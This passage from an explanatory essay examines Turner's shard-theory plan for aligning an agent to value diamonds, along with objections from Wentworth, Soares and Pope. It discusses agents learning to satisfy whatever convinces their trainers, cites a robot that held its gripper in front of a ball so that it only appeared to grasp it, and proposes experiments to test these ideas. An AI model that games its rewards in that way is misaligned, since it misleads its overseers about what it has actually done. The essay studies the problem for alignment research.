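Turner accepts that any agent will sometimes choose a plan because it overrates that plan, but expects the errors to be modest. The essay includes a rough program for how an agent might plan. It starts from doing nothing, considers five changes at a time, and accepts the first one predicted to yield more diamonds. This selects for errors much less strongly than picking the best of a billion plans. But the program repeats the step until it finds no further improvement, and it judges every change by the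 same fallible test, so errors could still build up over a long search.

### Can an agent avoid fooling itself?

Turner's hardest case is an agent that has a serious flaw and knows it. Suppose the agent wants diamonds, but the part of its network that recognises diamond-making plans also responds very strongly to plans for growing bacteria in certain diamond-shaped formations on the third Tuesday of the year. Late in training, the agent learns that it would favour such a plan if it considered one in detail. But it also predicts that the plan would produce no diamonds, so it has no reason to consider it. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* compares this to friendship. Someone who wants to spend time with friends won't look for a way to trick themselves into feeling that they are, because they can predict that they would end up daydreaming alone.

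The bacteria example works because the agent predicts the plan's result correctly and only its reaction to the plan is wrong. If its concept of a diamond included the bacteria, it would predict plenty of "diamonds" and grow them without noticing any mistake. An agent that avoids fooling itself protects the values it has, which may not be the ones its engineers intended, but Turner treats this as a separate problem. A child who prefers mocha to a parent's latte isn't searching for errors in the parent's taste. Turner agrees, though, that an AI that wanted only paperclips would be disastrous for people.

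The line between careful thinking and self-deception is also unclear. A donor who reasons for years about how to do the most good may end up supporting a cause that once seemed absurd to them. They may have learned something, or they may have searched long enough to find an argument that persuades them only because of a weakness in their judgment. Turner has not yet given a rule for deciding which attractive plans an agent should leave unexamined, though he thinks the problem can be solved. Human experience is mixed evidence, since people rarely set out to deceive themselves but many still fall for scams and cults.

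In the essay, Turner imagines Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objecting that becoming smarter seems to involve considering more options, which would bring back the danger of picking an overrated one. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it. The imagined Soares then points out that the AI must solve its own alignment problem by making sure its later versions keep its values.

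Turner agrees, but thinks the AI would find this easier than people do. According to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI could read and rewrite its own parameters, study its training records, and test changes on an isolated copy with automatic alarms. These advantages would come only after early training had shaped its values. Until then, people would have to give the right rewards.

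### What ten wrong rewards could do

Turner distinguishes between rewarding the situations that occur in training and correctly grading every plan an AI could imagine. The diamond plan requires only the first, which is much easier. Wentworth's main objection is that people will make mistakes even when rewarding training situations, and that the agent may learn those mistakes.

Some reward mistakes are fairly harmless. Turner considers a trainer who rewards 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, and expects the agent to end up somewhat more drawn to cut gems. Wentworth agrees that missing rewards are usually not dangerous. Rewarding the agent for approaching a convincing fake is dangerous because it strengthens a shard for things that look like diamonds, which may override the diamond shard when the two later conflict.

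The agent can learn this without understanding its trainers, because a simple pattern in their mistakes is enough. Wentworth gives the example of a robot trained on human feedback, which learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

Wentworth expects training to increase a component's weight exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly. Suppose one shard responds to diamonds and another to whatever convinces the trainer. They start with equal weight and agree on 990 of 1,000 scenes. In the other ten, the trainer rewards the approach to a fake. If the second shard gives each of these rewards twice the probability that the first one does, each is worth one bit and doubles the odds in the second shard's favour:

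odds after ten mistakes = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

The 990 scenes on which they agree don't affect the odds. Even if the diamond shard had started 100 to 1 ahead, it would finish about 10 to 1 behind.

Turner finds it more plausible that the effect is roughly linear, so a small share of mistakes causes a small change in the agent's values. The table compares the exponential rule with a linear one, in which a shard's weight is proportional to the number of scenes it gets right.

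| Rewarded fakes in 1,000 scenes | Odds against the diamond shard, exponential rule | Odds against the diamond shard, linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.001 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |

Adding fakes that the trainer recognises and penalises weakens a shard that responds to anything shiny and clear, but not one that responds to whatever convinces the trainer, because that shard doesn't respond to fakes the trainer recognises.

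### Is reward training like prediction?

Turner replies that this calculation describes a system learning to predict labels, where every example pulls the network towards a fixed answer, and that reward training instead strengthens whatever led to the actions the agent took. An agent that never approaches a fake therefore can't learn from the reward it would have received for doing so.

Turner also imagines only 50 to 1,000 rewards at this early stage. The agent would have a concept of diamonds by then but never have seen its trainers at work. Later tasks, such as games in which it collects diamonds, would mostly strengthen the diamond shard. Turner adds that human values clearly don't follow the exponential rule.

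The two kinds of training do differ, but this doesn't rule out exponential effects. Suppose an agent can either seek real diamonds, which earns 0.99 points on average, or seek whatever convinces the trainer, which earns 1 point. Ideal reward training with a KL penalty of weight b multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the second strategy over the first by exp(0.01/b). That factor is about 2.7 when b = 0.01 and about 22,000 when b = 0.001. A small advantage in reward can therefore become overwhelming if the penalty is small enough and the agent tries both strategies.

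Wentworth says his objection doesn't depend on the exponential rate. The shard that fits the rewards slightly better could also win because training is long and varied, because training is good at finding the best fit, or because only the strongest shard affects each decision.

Quintin Pope points out that neural networks often memorise exceptions instead of working out the process that caused them. Ten unrelated mistakes might therefore leave ten memorised exceptions and an intact diamond shard. Experiments with reward models fit part of each view. Randomly swapped labels did limited damage, especially after weight averaging, but the models readily learned a consistent preference for long answers. However, reward models are trained to predict people's choices, so these experiments can't show whether an agent's own values form in the same way.

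### Many shards with one shared weakness

Pope expects training to produce many shards with slightly different versions of "diamond", not to replace the diamond shard with the wrong one. For example, the agent might prefer polished diamonds to rough ones but still want diamonds.

Wentworth doubts that a collection of shards would be safer than a single goal. If every shard is an imperfect proxy, some plans will probably exploit all of them at once, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. For instance, a perfect imitation diamond could satisfy the shards for seeing diamonds, being near them and acquiring them. The same problem of shared error limits ensembles of judges. Turner again answers that the agent isn't searching for whatever excites its shards most. But the agent could also encounter a convincing imitation by accident, or because another agent put it there.

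Wentworth also argues that varied shards needn't produce varied behaviour. Suppose 100 equally strong shards each vote for or against a plan, and the plan goes ahead if most are in favour. Twenty of them respond to the same feature and always vote together, while the other 80 vote independently at random. The decision matches the twenty's vote about 98% of the time. If the feature is one that trainers often mistake for a diamond, the agent will behave almost as though that feature were its only goal.

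### Vetoes and bargains

Variety would matter more if each shard could block a plan. Wentworth describes such a case but considers it unlikely. In this invented example, the numbers are how much better or worse each shard rates each plan than doing nothing.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Seeing diamonds | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project images of diamonds everywhere | −1 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
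| Build a diamond mine | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that added up the numbers would project the images. If each shard had a veto, the shard for real diamonds would block that plan, and the agent would build the mine.

This protection requires at least one shard to match what the engineers wanted. If the first shard also treated the images as diamonds, it would favour them too. Each shard must also be able to predict how a plan would affect what it favours. A simple shard that makes an agent walk towards a visible diamond can't do this.

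Vetoes can also leave an agent unable to act, though Turner doesn't expect shards to have them. If each plan has an independent 90% chance of satisfying each shard, about 35% of plans will satisfy ten shards, but only one in 38,000 will satisfy a hundred. The agent would have to make trade-offs between shards, for example by combining a plan that doesn't satisfy one shard with another that compensates for it.

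He does expect something like bargaining once an agent understands itself, and he thinks that having more shards then makes it more likely that some part of the agent wants what people want. Suppose each shard has a 10% chance of being one the engineers intended, and all the shards get equal shares of the agent's resources. With one shard, there is a 10% chance that the intended value gets all the resources, and otherwise it gets none. With ten independent shards, there is a 65% chance that intended values get at least a tenth of the resources.

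The expected share is 10% in both cases, so variety reduces the risk of total failure without improving the average result. Turner would rather have a guaranteed 10% of everything humanity could ever reach than a 20% chance of all of it. But if the ten shards all came from the same flawed lesson, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting anything would return to 10%.

The bargain would also protect weak shards less than strong ones. Turner guesses that the shards an agent endorsed on reflection would get resources roughly in proportion to their strength. An urge to avoid spiders might get nothing, because the agent might not endorse it. If ten mistaken rewards had left the diamond shard 1,000 times weaker than its rival, it would get about a thousandth of the resources.

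Turner's broader intuition comes from people. Someone who likes coffee and someone who doesn't want others to drink it would annoy each other, but they needn't become mortal enemies, and each could still enjoy a world the other had shaped. Wentworth replies that this has nothing to do with the number of shards, because people who like coffee want to drink some, not fill the universe with it. On this view, modest wants make disagreement safe, and a mind with a hundred unlimited wants could be as dangerous as a mind with one.

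One critic argues that shard theory describes simple reflexes at the start of training and something like negotiators at the end, without explaining how one becomes the other. Turner agrees that this gap is substantial. Shards that influence planning could grow out of reflexes that helped bring rewards closer, but how these shards would settle their conflicts is unknown.

### What survives reflection?

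Soares's critique of the diamond plan focuses on what happens when an agent tries to make its values consistent. The result may depend heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts between them. For example, most people couldn't kill 100,000 others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers or to care less about the people in front of them.

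The strongest feeling doesn't always survive reflection either. Some people greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what remains after they think it over. Soares therefore sees no reason to expect an agent with a strong diamond shard and many other shards to settle on making diamonds.

Turner answers that an agent that mainly values diamonds would reject any new set of values it expected to produce fewer of them. He accepts that some shards will disappear, but thinks we can partly predict which. Shards for kindness and empathy would oppose enjoyment of mockery because it conflicts directly with them. Shards for diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, so both can gain by dividing these up. For instance, if one kind of comet is better for making diamonds and another for staples, each shard can take the kind that suits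 it.

This answer assumes that the diamond shard is active while the agent reflects. A person may feel an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it without concluding that eating ice cream is morally important. Shards connected with planning, learning or gaining power might have more influence on reflection because the agent uses them when it reflects. Engineers could reward an agent for concluding, when it reflects, that it should make more diamonds, but that might only teach it to state the conclusion.

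A commenter on *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that reflection eventually turns many values into one. Suppose the hard-working boy has to study remotely on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. His old habits depended on classrooms and classmates, so they no longer fit. But he can notice what those habits were for, adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal, and plan around the new distractions. A more capable agent might do this with all its values and combine them into a single goal. That goal could differ greatly from the agent's original values, as when a kind person adopts an extreme moral theory and does terrible things in its name.

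Another commenter replies that the boy's existing shards must have led him to adopt the goal, so they are still in control. He also doubts that many children who value things like not killing and being a good friend abandon those values when they grow up. Even philosophers who endorse an extreme theory usually behave much like everyone else. This is somewhat reassuring about humans, but an advanced AI might be able to rewrite its own mind, which humans can't do.

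Turner himself expects many shard-based agents to end up with one consistent set of preferences. He and his critics therefore disagree more about what will remain of each shard after the shards combine than about whether they will combine.

Human evolution is the closest real precedent, and both sides can cite it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them many partial desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety. With contraception and greater wealth, fertility in many countries has fallen below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. Yet many people still want children for their own sake, so the original target has partly survived.

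### How long do early lessons last?

The diamond plan also works only if the values learned early in training survive the rest of it. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubts that they would, because very large networks may behave more like an ideal statistician, who reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in.

The commenter also describes how early lessons could last. A successful shard might take over nearby parts of the network, leaving competing shards less room to develop and helping it grow further. Larger networks also usually train on more data, which could make up for the smaller effect of each update. The commenter finds it suspiciously convenient that real training would depart from the ideal in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replies that this is no reason for the plan to fail, since effective learning methods may have useful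 properties, and some people do seem to acquire stable values this way.

Turner cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that image and text classifiers with different designs learn the same examples in a similar order. This suggests that we could learn something about the early training of larger networks from experiments on today's networks. But it doesn't show that what a network learns first controls what it values later.

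### What could settle the dispute

Turner and Wentworth disagree largely about whether a few shards or many govern each decision, and how quickly small errors in the rewards change the balance among shards. Engineers could test this by training agents to collect one kind of object while also rewarding them for a few convincing fakes. They would vary the number of rewarded fakes and the length of training, then let each agent choose between a real object and a fake. If the preference for fakes rose gradually with the number of rewarded fakes, that would support Turner. If a handful of rewarded fakes made the agents choose fakes almost every time, and longer training strengthened that preference, that would support Wentworth.

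In the game experiments, separating the stand-in from the intended goal in just 1% or 2% of the levels sometimes changed what the agents pursued. But the rewards in those levels were correct, so the experiments only hint at how much damage the same number of wrong rewards would do.

Researchers could also switch off parts of a trained network one at a time and count how many it takes to change a decision. In the maze-solving network, changing one internal signal often redirected the agent, even though its choices depended on several. A similar test on an agent given deliberately mistaken rewards could show whether its apparently separate values all depend on the same faulty feature.

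Turner's claim about self-deception needs a different experiment, in which researchers give an agent a known flaw in how it judges plans, tell it about the flaw, and let it choose whether to exploit, avoid or repair it. Turner predicts that a reflective agent would avoid or repair it. To find out how long the effects of early training last, researchers could train copies of one network on the same rewards in different orders and compare what the copies pursue in new situations. If larger networks ended up with increasingly similar goals regardless of the order, engineers couldn't rely on teaching the right value first.
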